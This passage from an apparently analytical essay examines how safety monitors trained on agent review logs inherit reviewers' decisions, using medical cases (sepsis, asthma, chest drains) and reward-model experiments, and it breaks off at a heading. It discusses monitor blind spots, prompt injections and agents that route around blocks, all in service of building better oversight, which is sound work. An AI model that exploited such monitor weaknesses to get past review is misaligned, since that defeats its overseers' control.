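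With the other numbers unchanged, this reversal begins only when reviewers stop about 97.5% of risky actions. If interventions fail to prevent even 3% of the harm, it does not happen even if reviewers stop every risky action. Human reviewers are unlikely to be this thorough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate recorded harm for the risky kind would be 35%, close to the true 40%. Reviewer inattention that ruins decision labels therefore does little damage to outcome labels.

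Automated reviewers are more thorough. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewing model approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, but denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (attacks that plant instructions in content the agent reads). If a reviewer blocked a recognisable kind of risky action at those rates, recorded harm would fall from 40% to 3.9% or 0.3%, respectively. Real categories mix dangerous and harmless actions, so actual block rates would probably be lower. Still, as companies hand review to effective models, logged outcomes become a worse guide to what the actions would do if run.

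### Does training learn the review policy?

The case that a monitor trained on outcomes learns the review policy has four premises:

- Reviewers' decisions depend on signs of danger.
- Those decisions change the outcome or the way the log records it.
- Training fits the record.
- People then use the monitor where decisions differ from those in the log.

If all four conditions hold, the score is too low for the actions that reviewers handled best, and somebody will rely on that score after those reviewers are gone.

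**Decisions depend on signs of danger.** This premise is the easiest to accept, because both human and automated reviewers block dangerous commands much more often than ordinary ones. If it were false, the recorded rates would be only mildly distorted. If reviewers stopped 9.8% of all actions at random, recorded harm would be 36% for risky actions and 0.9% for routine ones. Both rates would be about a tenth too low, but risky actions would still rank above routine ones, and a developer who knew the intervention rate could correct both figures by dividing them by the share of actions allowed to run. The dependence on danger can also be too weak to matter much, as when reviewers approve almost everything.

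**Decisions change the outcome or its record.** If users click past a warning and the action runs unchanged, recorded harm equals harm if run, so outcome labels are correct. Coston and colleagues note that the two match when decisions do not affect outcomes. A block stops the proposed command but may not stop the harm. Codex often took a safer route after a denial, but if an agent finds another way to do the same damage, recorded harm is closer to harm if run.

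An intervention can affect whether harm is recorded even when it doesn't change the outcome. A reviewer who intervenes is likely to look at what happened, while harm from an approved action may go unnoticed if nobody audits it. This makes interventions look more dangerous relative to approvals. The record also depends on what the developer enters as the outcome of stopped actions. The 8% in the invented log comes from entering a 0 for each of them. If the developer left those outcomes blank and trained only on allowed actions, the monitor would learn the correct 40%, as long as the log contained everything relevant that the reviewers had seen.

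Given enough data, the training penalty makes a monitor fit the log it is trained on. This doesn't apply to a monitor that works from written criteria, like auto mode's classifier, because it isn't fitted to the log. A language model fine-tuned on logs is an intermediate case, because it already has some general knowledge of which commands are destructive. That knowledge may survive training on a small log, but more records from the same reviewers would gradually replace it, so a larger log could make the monitor worse.

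Coston and colleagues tested this premise on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They trained two models to predict whether someone would refer the family again within six months. The observational model learned from all the calls, and the other learned only from calls that staff had not investigated. They then checked whether the scores also identified the cases that social workers later judged most serious. For placing a child outside the home, the observational model had an AUROC of 0.48 and the other model 0.62. For families that received services, the figures were 0.40 and 0.63.

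Placement and services are decisions, so these AUROCs measure agreement with social workers rather than harm to children. Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. But the observational model's AUROC of 0.40 means it tended to rank families who received services below those who did not, as the argument predicts if the services helped.

In simulations where they knew every outcome, Coston and colleagues found that a model given the decision as an extra input still underestimated risk for treated cases. The invented log shows why this can happen. A monitor given the decision learns a harm rate of 0% for blocked risky actions and 40% for allowed ones. It is useful only if someone sets the decision to "allowed" before reading the score, and if the model has learned the rate for allowed actions accurately.

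Some uses of a monitor don't change the review policy. A company forecasting next month's incidents, with the same reviewers and the same mix of actions, should use recorded harm. For the first version of the log, the correct forecast is 168 incidents per 10,000 actions, while a model of harm if run would predict 490. Similarly, if a second monitor checks only the actions that the usual reviewers have approved, its target is the rate of harm among approved actions. This is true even if the reviewers saw information missing from the log, as long as they keep reviewing in the same way.

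The result is different if the monitor replaces the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers stopped 99% of risky actions, and the log recorded blocked actions as harmless. The developer trains a monitor on the log, removes the reviewers and blocks any action that scores above 5%. Risky actions score 0.4% and routine ones 0.98%, so the monitor blocks nothing, and harmful outcomes rise from about 92 to 490 per 10,000 actions. Because the risky actions ran, the next log would include the harm they caused, and a monitor retrained on it would block them all. If the developer again recorded blocked actions as harmless, risky actions would look safe in the log after that.

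The error can occur even if no reviewers are dismissed. If a monitor's score determines which actions people review, actions that were safe only because people checked them may no longer be checked. Van Geloven and colleagues use the term "prediction paradox" for cases in which a prediction changes the decisions its accuracy depended on.

People do use recorded risk this way in medicine. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reports that British guidelines recommend considering statins for anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10% on the QRISK score. According to van Geloven and colleagues, the developers of the score's third version left out people already taking statins but ignored whether the others started them later. If many people of a certain type later took statins, the score understates the untreated risk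 for that type, and a doctor who reads it as untreated risk may prescribe too little. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a dispute over a widely used mortality score for hospital patients with Covid-19. Its creators recommended it for treatment decisions, but critics argued that it gave the risk of death only under the treatments in use when it was developed. *From algorithms to action* concludes that it takes a causal study or causal assumptions to show whether acting on a model's predictions would help patients, even if the model predicts outcomes accurately.

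### Traces of review in the inputs

A monitor that scores an action before review has no access to the decision on that action, but its input often includes evidence of earlier decisions or signs that a reviewer is likely to intervene.

Earlier denials are the clearest example. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path. Caper also returns the reason for a block, and its approver reads the session history, including shortened tool outputs. A monitor trained on full transcripts would have these messages in its context.

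Removing the messages doesn't remove every trace of a block. Auto mode's classifier receives no tool results, but it still receives the agent's tool calls, which can show a blocked command followed by a slightly different one. Users' messages can also reveal a block. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a user can clear some blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch of a force-push. People seldom write that precisely without a reason, so such a message probably often follows a denial.

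An earlier denial can make the next action look safer or more dangerous, depending on the agent. An agent that responds in good faith proposes something safer, so a monitor trained on such agents would learn that a denial predicts a safer next action. That prediction would be badly wrong for an agent looking for a way around the block.

Denials can also mislead a monitor even when they don't affect the next action, because they reveal how strict the reviewer is. Suppose that, in the first version of the invented log, an earlier denial appears in the transcript for 90% of the risky actions that reviewers stopped and 10% of those they allowed. Strict users might produce this pattern by denying many actions in a row. Of the 740 risky actions with an earlier denial, 720 never ran and eight did harm, so recorded harm is 1.1%. Of the 260 without one, 72 did harm, so recorded harm is 28%. Harm if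 run is 40% in both groups. A monitor trained on this log would learn to recognise strict users and would give their risky actions low scores even if nobody were going to review them.

The type of tool can also indicate whether an action will be reviewed. Auto mode's classifier skips ordinary edits inside the project but checks most shell commands and network requests. In a log of all these actions, recorded harm for ordinary edits is therefore close to their harm if run, while recorded harm for shell commands includes only the harm that review didn't prevent. A monitor that compares the two would underestimate the danger of shell commands relative to edits. The review system can also add evidence of review to the log. When a command would discard any unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. That result is good evidence about harm,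 but its presence also shows that Claude Code's designers already considered the command destructive.

Deleting every such trace would discard useful information, because an agent that keeps trying after several denials deserves suspicion. Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Harm to a particular person

Harm if run is a rate among similar actions, whereas counterfactual harm is the chance that running an action leaves a particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, explain the idea with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and the second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. The first kills nobody, but 10%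 of patients given the second die from it when they would have survived untreated.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define this for an outcome U that is 1 if the person fares well and 0 if not. The expected counterfactual harm of a decision d₁, compared with a baseline decision d₀ in context c, is

E[max{0, U(d₀) − U(d₁)} | c].

The expression inside the brackets is 1 only when the person would have fared well under the baseline and fares badly under d₁. Bellot and colleagues use it to describe what an AI system believes about the harm it does, but the formula works with any model of outcomes. For an agent's action, with blocking as the baseline, it becomes

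P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 | x, a),

the probability that the action does harm if it runs and that no harm occurs if a reviewer blocks it.

When blocking always prevents harm, counterfactual harm equals harm if run, which is 40% for the risky actions. The two can differ when harm might happen even if the action is blocked. For example, if a scheduled clean-up would have removed a file an hour later, deleting it now causes no counterfactual harm compared with blocking the deletion. Blocking can also cause harm, for example by stopping a security update. Counterfactual harm also depends on the baseline. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard practice. For an agent, one could compare its action with what a competent colleague would have done.

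Outcome rates usually can't determine counterfactual harm, because it depends on how often the same case would turn out harmful both with and without intervention. When intervening halves the harm, 40% of risky actions do harm if they run and 20% do harm if a reviewer intervenes. Counterfactual harm is 20% if the intervention only prevents harm in half of the cases that would have gone wrong, and 40% if it prevents harm in all of them but causes new harm in others. Bellot and colleagues also conclude that outcome rates give only limits, but their printed formula appears to contain an error. It gives a range of 30% to 50% for the second treatment, although the true figure is 10% and the definition itself implies a range of 0% to 20%.

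Harm if run is usually enough to decide whether to let an action run. If blocking is risky, you also need the rate of harm after a block. Counterfactual harm matters more for assigning blame or compensation. It also matters to anyone who thinks causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one.

The stronger quantity is easier to study in software than in medicine. A doctor can't treat a patient, observe the result and then return the patient to their earlier state. Caper does roughly this with a workspace. It saves a snapshot, runs the command, records the effects and restores the snapshot if the approver blocks the command. In principle, a researcher could follow both versions of the same session and compare them. Restoring the snapshot can't undo effects outside the sandbox, so Caper disables network access while the command runs. A command that depends on the time or on chance may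 also behave differently the next time it runs.

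## Evidence that predictors learn the intervention

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a monitor on a review log and measures how much of the review policy it learns. The closest measured cases come from hospitals, which keep detailed records and give the most treatment to the patients who look sickest. Some medical models learned to use a treatment as a sign of disease. Others learned to predict low risk for a dangerous condition because doctors treated it so well. An experiment on reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, tested a related problem under controlled conditions.

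### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space around it. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays to detect 14 chest conditions. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain.

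The network's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients doctors had already treated. These patients least need an alert because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

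This gap doesn't prove that the network used the drain. The images with drains also had more accurate labels, and a lung that needs a drain may have collapsed further, which makes the collapse easier to spot. A better test uses images in which relying on the drain would give the wrong answer.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard image network to detect collapsed lungs. In the training images, 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other lungs did not. When they tested the network on images in which every collapsed lung had a drain and no other lung did, its AUROC was 0.995. When only the lungs that had not collapsed had drains, its AUROC was 0.23, which means it ranked the wrong image higher in about 77% of pairs. Difficult images or poor labels would push an AUROC towards 0.5, but not this far below it.

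The test set had only 100 images, and another classifier produced the drain labels, although Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions. On a second collection of X-rays, the misaligned AUROC was 0.50, so there the drain reduced the network's performance to chance rather than below it.

The training penalty explains why this happens. If half of the training images show a collapsed lung, the condition is present in 75% of the images with a drain and 25% of those without. When the lungs' appearance is uninformative, the scores that minimize the penalty are therefore 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. Kina and Petersen corrected for this by rescaling the scores in each group as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both. AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on misaligned images and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on aligned ones. The correction did not change the network, so the network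 must already have contained useful information about the lungs that the drain had outweighed. On two larger pretrained models the correction went too far, and they then did better on misaligned images (0.87 and 0.89) than on aligned ones (0.76 and 0.73).

The method requires knowing whether each new image shows a drain. The equivalent in an agent's transcript would be an earlier denial, which software can find easily. But the method also assumes that the difference between the groups is an artifact of the data, which may not be true of agents that persist after a denial.

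### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American medical-records software company, released a model that gave each hospital patient a sepsis score every 20 minutes. Its inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024).

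To test how much the result depended on when the model made its predictions, they took each patient's highest score within three time windows. The longest ran until the patient left hospital. The second ended when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The shortest ended then too, or earlier if a doctor ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders suggests that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

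| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. An evaluation that includes predictions up to that point can therefore credit the model with many warnings that came after a doctor had acted. The AUROC fell the most, to 0.53, when the researchers used only the blood culture order as the cutoff. Doctors may place that order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Using the first order for fluids as the cutoff made almost no difference (0.61).

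A shorter window also gives the model less data. Patients who developed sepsis had a median of 79 orders on record when they met the sepsis criteria, but 22 at the first sign of treatment. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues divided the cases into five groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse when tested on predictions made before treatment than on those made before the criteria were met, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew.

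They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model, which did use doctors' orders, fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. If the shorter window otherwise hurt both models equally, the orders account for only about 0.06 of the Epic model's loss, and some of that may come from the test results that orders produce.

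Using each patient's highest score may have lowered the figures further. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while half of the other patients stayed more than 86 hours. Many patients without sepsis therefore had much longer to reach a high score by chance, which could help explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5.

Most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had recognised sepsis, when an alert adds little to what they know. This is the study's main practical conclusion, and it holds whatever caused the decline. It is less certain that the model had learned the treatment, because nobody removed the orders from its inputs and scored the same patients again. Kamran and colleagues attribute the decline to both reliance on signs of treatment and a lack of early data. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis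 detection*, Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says only that the team suspects some of the model's data encode doctors' suspicions.

### The second version of the sepsis model

The performance of the first version of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train further on their own records.

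*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis. At the University of Michigan, where the earlier study was done, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 between these two measures. A sepsis model can therefore do fairly well before doctors act.

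The label also depends on doctors, which makes the model's success harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients whose infections nobody suspected counted as not having sepsis. Even a score from before the first order therefore partly predicts what doctors will do, much as a monitor predicts whether a reviewer will deny an action. The model's alerts were also active during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis. However, recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

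Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hid the scores from clinicians, which avoided the problem with alerts. In 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, the second version had an AUROC of 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis. The AUROC did not fall when the researchers counted only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test.

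Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there was no significant loss of accuracy in predictions made before doctors recognised sepsis. The drop to 0.75 looks substantial, but its cause is unclear. Another accuracy measure, which tends to be higher when a condition is more common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the analysis covered sicker patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out.

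A model can be useful even if it partly repeats what doctors already think. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared 14,254 hospital visits after doctors could see Epic's scores with 86,884 earlier ones. Mortality in the later visits was 1.21%, while models trained on the earlier records predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted. But the later period lasted only four months, and other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to these differences.

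### Asthma and pneumonia

In the X-ray and sepsis studies, the label records whether the patient had a disease, and treatment does not change that label. When the label records the patient's outcome after treatment, the error can be in the opposite direction.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes an American project from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, which was effective enough to outweigh the extra danger from asthma. If a hospital had relied on the rule and sent these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their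 risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowered risk, as logistic regression had. They could have fixed that error in the networks, but decided not to use them because they had no way of finding similar errors they didn't know about. With logistic regression, they could see the asthma error and correct it by changing one number.

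Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 of the patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Its AUROC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, and it too had learned that asthma lowers risk. Accuracy tests could not reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern made predictions more accurate for both groups.

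The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause. Patients without a recorded result for one blood test also had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A review log could mislead a monitor in the same way if some fields contain a value only when a reviewer was already concerned or a permission system had already flagged the action.

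The explanation for the asthma pattern is persuasive but rests on medical knowledge, because nobody measured how these patients would have fared without intensive care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner. If they arrive with less advanced pneumonia, part of their lower risk would remain even if the hospital changed its admission policy. The records don't show how large that part is. The child-welfare study described earlier provides firmer evidence of an error in this direction, because it measured a ranking worse than chance for families who later received services.

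The pneumonia data did not record intensive care as an input, but the model still learned its effect through asthma, which was the reason for the care. Removing signs of treatment from the inputs would therefore not have solved the problem. Caruana and colleagues mention possible repairs, such as deleting the asthma term or making it positive by hand. Another is to record every asthma patient as a death, but they note that this confuses care with death. Labelling every blocked command as harmful would similarly confuse blocking with harm.

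Some users would not want any of these repairs. In later slides, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as correct for insurers but needing repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer needs the equivalent of recorded harm, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs the equivalent of harm if run.

### Reward models

Hospital researchers cannot easily vary how closely treatment follows danger to see how the error grows. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a comparable experiment on reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses and produce scores that then help train the chatbot.

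The experiment used a public dataset with two parts. In one part, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the less harmful response. A person's objective is a confounder because it affected both the kind of prompt they wrote and the response they preferred. A reward model trained on this data may learn to judge responses by the type of prompt instead of the objective it should apply.

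Other researchers had already added artificial labels that judged each pair of responses by the opposite objective. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created six training sets of 30,000 examples each, in which the objective matched the type of prompt in 50% to 100% of cases. They used an unchanged language model, Llama-3-8B, to convert the text into numbers, and trained small networks on those numbers. The basic network received the objective as an extra input. An "adversarial" version discouraged the network from storing information that revealed the type of prompt. They trained each version five times and tested it on matched and mismatched examples.

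| Matched examples in training | Basic, tested on mismatched | Adversarial, tested on mismatched | Basic, tested on matched | Adversarial, tested on matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so on mismatched examples the basic network lost about half its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy on matched examples rose over the same range. A developer who tested it only on data like the training set would have thought it was improving.

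The adversarial version helped only when the training data contained some mismatched examples. With 3,000 of them among the 30,000, it reached 58.9% on mismatched tests, but with none it did slightly worse than the basic network. In a review log, the equivalent examples might be the few dangerous-looking actions that reviewers let through.

A second experiment shows that even an imperfect correlation can make a predictor less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar computed preferences from two qualities of each response, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. When they raised the correlation between the two qualities in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The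 correlation in the whole dataset was 0.63, so a strong correlation can occur without anyone creating it.

Reviewers at a company could produce a similar pattern. Suppose security staff review changes to live systems and judge them by risk, while developers review edits to their own code and judge each edit by whether they asked for it. A monitor trained on both sets of decisions might learn to look for security risks only in changes to live systems and miss a dangerous edit to a developer's code.

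But the experiment includes nothing like an intervention that prevents an outcome, which is the central feature of a review log. The mismatched labels were also artificial. In one respect the networks had an easier task than a monitor would, because they received each person's objective as an input. A log often omits a reviewer's reasons, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real users' objectives are usually hidden too.

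### From hospitals to agent logs

The conditions that produced these errors also exist in agent logs. Reviewers stop dangerous-looking actions more often than others, and transcripts show many of the reviewers' earlier decisions. Changing the type of model offers little protection, since the errors appeared in readable rules, logistic regression and neural networks. Ordinary testing did not reveal them, because the test data came from the same doctors or users as the training data.

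An agent's log could be more misleading than a hospital's in some ways. Patients sometimes die despite treatment, so medical records retain some evidence of how dangerous a condition is, but a successful block leaves no evidence of how dangerous the action was. A company can also replace its human reviewers with a model in a single software update, after which a monitor trained on the old decisions may be wrong immediately. And unlike a disease, an agent may find a monitor's weaknesses, as the Atari agent did in Road Runner.

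We also have good reasons to expect smaller errors in monitors. Epic's model scored patients throughout their stay, so its inputs included doctors' responses to the illness it was predicting. If a monitor scores an action before review, its inputs don't include the response to that action. The sepsis result is therefore most relevant to developers who build training examples from completed sessions and accidentally include messages from after the decision. Time windows like those of Kamran and colleagues could help detect this mistake.

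Human reviewers of agents also intervene less reliably than the doctors in the pneumonia data, who usually sent asthma patients to intensive care. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request. If most dangerous actions run, their outcomes appear in the log, and the recorded harm is close to the harm that would occur if every action ran. This argument is weaker for automated reviewers, which block far more of the dangerous actions.

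Pretraining may also help. An X-ray network has to learn what a collapsed lung looks like largely from labelled images, whereas a language model's pretraining already covers some of which commands are destructive. The two pretrained models that Kina and Petersen tested offer some support for this. Before any correction, their AUROCs on misaligned images were 0.57 and 0.64, compared with 0.23 for the standard network. Both still scored higher on aligned images, at about 0.90, so they also relied on the drain, but less heavily.

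That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge. Kina and Petersen trained only a small classifier on top of the pretrained models but retrained the whole standard network, so the standard network had more opportunity to learn about drains. A company that retrains an entire language model on its logs might see a larger error. The reward-model networks were also built on a pretrained language model and still failed on mismatched examples.

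General knowledge about commands doesn't include the details of a particular workspace, such as what its Makefile deletes. Prior knowledge could even strengthen the error, because a language model already associates refusal messages with danger and may quickly learn to rely on them.

The clearest difference from medicine is that software actions can often be replayed. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. A developer could run a sample of blocked commands in a sandbox, as Caper does before approval, and compare the results with the monitor's scores. This test works best for commands that only affect files. A sandbox can show that an agent tried to send a message or make a payment, but not how the recipient would have reacted or whether anyone could have recovered the money.

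## Blocked actions without outcomes and reasons missing from the log

Most review logs don't record what a blocked action would have done, though running blocked commands in a sandbox can supply some of the missing outcomes. The logs may also lack something the reviewer knew when deciding. These are separate problems, although people often treat them as one. Missing outcomes alone do limited damage. In the invented log of 10,000 actions, the risky actions that reviewers allowed still showed the correct harm rate of 40%. If the reviewers had known more than the log recorded, the allowed actions would have been safer than blocked ones that looked the same, and the log would not show by how much.

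### Selective labels

A dataset has selective labels when it contains outcomes only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term, using bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant, the court does not learn whether they would have missed a hearing, and judges do not choose at random whom to release.

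D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to reject a loan that the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records when the model would have approved a loan that they had refused. A safety monitor's most dangerous mistake is to allow a harmful action that reviewers used to block, and that mistake can't be detected from a review log.

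For actions that look the same in the log, let b be the share that reviewers blocked, r the rate of harm among those they allowed, and m the rate at which the blocked ones would have done harm. Then

harm if run = (1 − b)·r + b·m.

The log records b and r but not m. Developers usually handle blocked actions in one of three ways, each of which amounts to guessing m.

| Treatment of blocked actions | Implied guess | What the monitor learns |
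|---|---|---|
| Drop them | m = r | How often allowed actions did harm |
| Call them safe | m = 0 | Recorded harm, which falls as reviewers block more |
| Call them harmful | m = 1 | How often an action was blocked or did harm |

Labeling blocked actions safe is the hardest option to defend, because it assumes that reviewers never blocked anything dangerous. Labeling them harmful assumes that every blocked action would have caused harm, but developers often step in because an agent has misunderstood the task. Dropping them from the training data assumes that they were no more dangerous than allowed actions that look the same in the log, which is reasonable only if the log contains nearly everything the reviewers knew.

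*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) compares two of these treatments in simulations of medical testing, where researchers often count untested patients as healthy. In one setting, simulated doctors tested a quarter of 20,000 people. The median AUROC was 0.657 for a model trained with untested people counted as healthy and 0.815 for one trained only on tested people. The recorded features contained everything the doctors knew about the disease, so these simulations show the effect of missing outcomes without the added effect of unrecorded reasons.

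Leaving untested people out of the training data was less reliable than its median AUROC suggests. When Chang and Wiens varied how the disease depended on the features, its AUROC fell as low as 0.623. Their own method fills in missing outcomes with the model's estimates and repeatedly revises them, accounting for how likely each person was to be tested. Its median was slightly lower than that of leaving out the untested, at 0.787, but its worst result was 0.768. On records of 5,301 hospital patients with simulated testing decisions, their method had a median of 0.620, which was better than leaving out the untested. A model trained on every outcome had a median of 0.633. Their method still can't learn anything about a type of patient whom doctors never test.

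### A reason the log doesn't contain

Suppose an agent proposes 100 delete commands that look identical in the log. Half would delete production data, which a live service depends on, and 90% of these would do harm. The other half would delete test data, and 2% of these would do harm. The reviewers know which database each command would reach, but the log doesn't record it. They block 90% of the production deletions and none of the test deletions. The table gives the expected numbers.

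| | Production | Test | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Blocked | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Allowed | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Allowed and harmful | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Harmful if all had run | 45 | 1 | 46 |

Of the 55 allowed commands, 10% did harm, but 46% of all the commands, including the blocked ones, would do harm if run. A monitor trained only on the allowed commands would learn to predict a 10% rate of harm. If it then replaced the reviewers and let all the commands through, they would do more than four times as much harm as it predicted.

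The database is a hidden confounder because it affects both the reviewers' decision and the harm, and the log doesn't record it even though the reviewers could see it. Information that neither the reviewers nor the log had would not confound the data. If the reviewers had been unable to tell the databases apart, they would have blocked commands on both kinds equally often, and 46% of the allowed commands would have done harm.

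More data of the same kind doesn't correct the estimate. With 55 allowed commands, a 95% confidence interval around the 10% extends about eight points either way. With a hundred times as many, it would extend less than one point, so the developer would become more confident in the wrong number. Recording which database each command targets would solve the problem. The monitor could then learn a harm rate of 90% for production and 2% for test data. Half the commands are of each kind, so the average is 46%, the correct rate.

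### When allowed actions can stand for blocked ones

Coston and colleagues give three conditions under which the outcomes of allowed actions can be used to correctly estimate what blocked actions would have led to, but agent logs can violate all three. The conditions are no hidden confounder, overlap (every kind of action has some chance of being allowed), and outcomes that don't depend on decisions about other actions.

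The assumption of no hidden confounder is especially doubtful when the reviewer is the agent's own user, who knows what they meant by "clean up old branches", which files have a backup and what a colleague said that morning. The agent's reasons for choosing a command can also be missing from the log. The assumption is easier to satisfy when a model reviews the actions. If the log stores exactly what the model received, the model had no information that the log lacks. Randomness in the model's answers doesn't violate the assumption, because it is unrelated to harm.

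If a fixed rule always blocks a kind of command, the log contains no outcomes for it. Consistent human decisions can leave the same gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that overlap, which means every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed, is seldom a reasonable assumption with selective labels, because experts make the same decision every time in the easiest cases. The law can also remove overlap. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to these cases.

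Automated reviewers that help meet the first condition make overlap harder to achieve. Codex's reviewing model denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. At that rate, a developer would need about 14,000 attempts to observe 100 outcomes. Recording more detail can also reveal a lack of overlap. If the reviewers in the example had blocked every production deletion, recording the database in the log would have removed the hidden confounder but shown that there were no outcomes for production deletions.

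D'Amour's "no interference" condition requires that the outcome of one action not depend on decisions about other actions. This may hold reasonably well for loans, since refusing one applicant seldom changes whether another repays. It fails when a blocked agent tries another route, as Codex did after four of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot. Suppose a reviewer blocks a command to delete a table, the agent writes a script that empties the table instead, and a second reviewer allows the script. The log now contains a blocked deletion and a harmful script, but the agent would not have written the script if the first reviewer had allowed the deletion.

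Allowed actions can also affect one another. Deleting a backup does no harm while the original exists, but it can be disastrous after the agent has deleted the original. A developer can partly avoid this problem by counting everything that happens between a decision and the end of the session as the decision's outcome. That leaves fewer independent records, and the developer must also specify how reviewers would handle the agent's later actions.

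### Worst-case bounds

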